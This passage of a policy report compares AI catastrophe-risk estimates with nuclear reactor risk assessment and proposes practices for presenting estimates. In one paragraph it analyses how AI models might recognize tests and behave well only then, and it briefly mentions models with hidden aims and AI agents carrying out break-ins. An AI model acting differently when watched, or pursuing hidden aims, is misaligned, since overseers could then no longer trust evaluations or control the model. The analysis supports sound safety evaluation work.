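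The summary problem is at least as serious for AI as it was for reactors, because many AI estimates consist of little more than a headline number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

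The choice of unit can also mislead readers, as it did with the estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in 10,000 per model per year. If 20 such models run for ten years and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2 percent. The two figures describe the same risk, but few people would react to them in the same way.

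### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor's design lasts for decades, so NRC analysts could recalculate the risk at Surry and Peach Bottom fourteen years after WASH-1400. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two months after Claude Opus 5. An assessment that took three years, as the Study did, would describe a model that its developer had long since replaced. Jackson and colleagues add that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, and that a single attack scenario might not represent even one year of risk. Updating the risk models often would help, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the people and money to keep up.

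AI models may also behave differently when people test them. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. But if it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does, only 100 tests are informative and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. Reactor analysts had to ask whether a pump would survive the heat and steam of an accident, but they did not have to consider whether it could recognize a test.

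Misuse also makes AI risk harder to estimate. Rasmussen's team could leave sabotage out of its total, but much of the AI risk that analysts want to quantify comes from people deliberately trying to cause harm. Cybercrime is common enough to provide a baseline, but terrorism with biological weapons is too rare.

Nobody had seen a core melt in a commercial reactor when Rasmussen's team made its estimate, and the committee did not reject the calculation for that reason. It observed that theory alone can give a reliable probability for a simple system, such as a symmetrical coin. Reactor analysts had tested physics and engineers who knew the equipment. AI analysts have little relevant experience and much less theory about when a model will develop hidden aims, so their difficulty is more than the lack of a past catastrophe.

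The record eventually provided a rough check on the Study. Jackson and colleagues describe a harder problem for AI analysts, who need outcomes to validate a model of catastrophe but build the model to help prevent those outcomes. Less serious events could provide a partial check, as they did in the NRC's precursor studies. AI researchers have documented near misses poorly so far, and the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 would be good cases to start with.

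### Whether to quantify the risk at all

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case against using probabilities of AI-caused extinction in public policy. A forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, but extinction from AI has none. Theory can also justify a probability, as it does for large asteroid impacts, because scientists have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. No such theory exists for losing control of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and in the 2022 tournament the estimates from the upper quarter of AI specialists were at least 100 times those from the lower quarter of superforecasters.

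A forecaster's track record does not help much in judging their estimates of very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another. Someone who habitually exaggerates rare risks could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and that it cannot do so with these estimates. They would still let companies use such forecasts privately, and they support forecasts of nearer events such as economic effects.

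One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. In another response, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argued that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. This argument supports forecasts about the next few years better than forecasts about extinction, which nobody will be able to score.

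*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers on the grounds that decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning against the launch. It dismisses the worry that this reasoning would let any tiny risk block any project, because the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny.

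Jackson and colleagues, some of whom build such models, want to quantify the risk with a method suited to the decision. They suggest that several imperfect models may be more useful than one. Two models could give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. This is a good argument for using the numbers to rank risks, the purpose for which the Lewis Committee most trusted WASH-1400's method. But a developer cannot decide from a ranking alone whether to release an AI model, since even the smallest risk on the list may be too large.

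According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), nuclear regulators still combine probabilities with deterministic analysis, the older approach of designing for a prescribed list of accidents. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI by Touzet and colleagues, which combines firm guarantees against outcomes that are unacceptable at any probability with probabilistic estimates for the rest. This would reduce the damage from a wrong estimate, but it is unclear what guarantee a developer could give against a model with hidden aims.

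Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against surveys and unexplained personal estimates, and weaker against models of cybercrime, because records exist for the parts of those models. They also place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and treat the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk as outside their subject. A developer who exposes the public to a risk because an estimate is low has a similar burden. That burden remains even if numbers are rejected, because the developer will still say that the risk is low. Asking for an upper bound and the reasons for it at least gives outsiders something to dispute.

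### Presenting an estimate

The following practices draw on the Lewis Committee's criticisms, Ord and colleagues' formula and the workshop's discussion. The combination is this report's inference, and no regulator requires all of them.

- State the event, the period and the unit. "Low risk" should say of what, over how long, and for one model or for all of them. Give the total for the number of models that the developer expects to run.
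- Say which safeguards the estimate assumes. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI, unlike asteroid impacts, has no clear baseline without human action, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a usable product.
- Label each input as a measurement, a model result or a judgment, and put calculated risks next to observed ones only with the same labels.
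- Show the result with independent safeguards and with shared failures, and explain the choice between them.
- Give a range and the mean, and say which uncertainties the range leaves out. Where the data support only a bound, give the bound.
- List the paths that the analysis excludes. Call the total a lower bound if nobody has an argument that the excluded paths are small.
- Estimate the chance that the main argument is wrong and the risk if it is, even roughly.
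- Have a separate team try to show that the risk is high. Ord and colleagues suggest that this team and the original analysts take turns criticizing each other's work, and they consider independent replication the most effective way to remove errors.
- Say in advance which test result or incident would change the conclusion.
- Have the outside reviewers approve the summary as well as the analysis, and carry the range into the press release.

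For the three safeguards in the earlier example, a developer might estimate that between 2 and 30 percent of failures have a common cause. It could then report that between one in 5,000 and one in 300 misuse attempts would get past all three safeguards. At 1,000 attempts a year, that is between one success every five years and about three a year. It would add that the failure rates come from its own attacks on the safeguards, that the common-cause share is a judgment, and that the figures exclude stolen copies of the model. It would also commit to withdrawing the estimate if more than three attempts succeeded in a year. A reader who disagreed with any of these points could recalculate the estimate.
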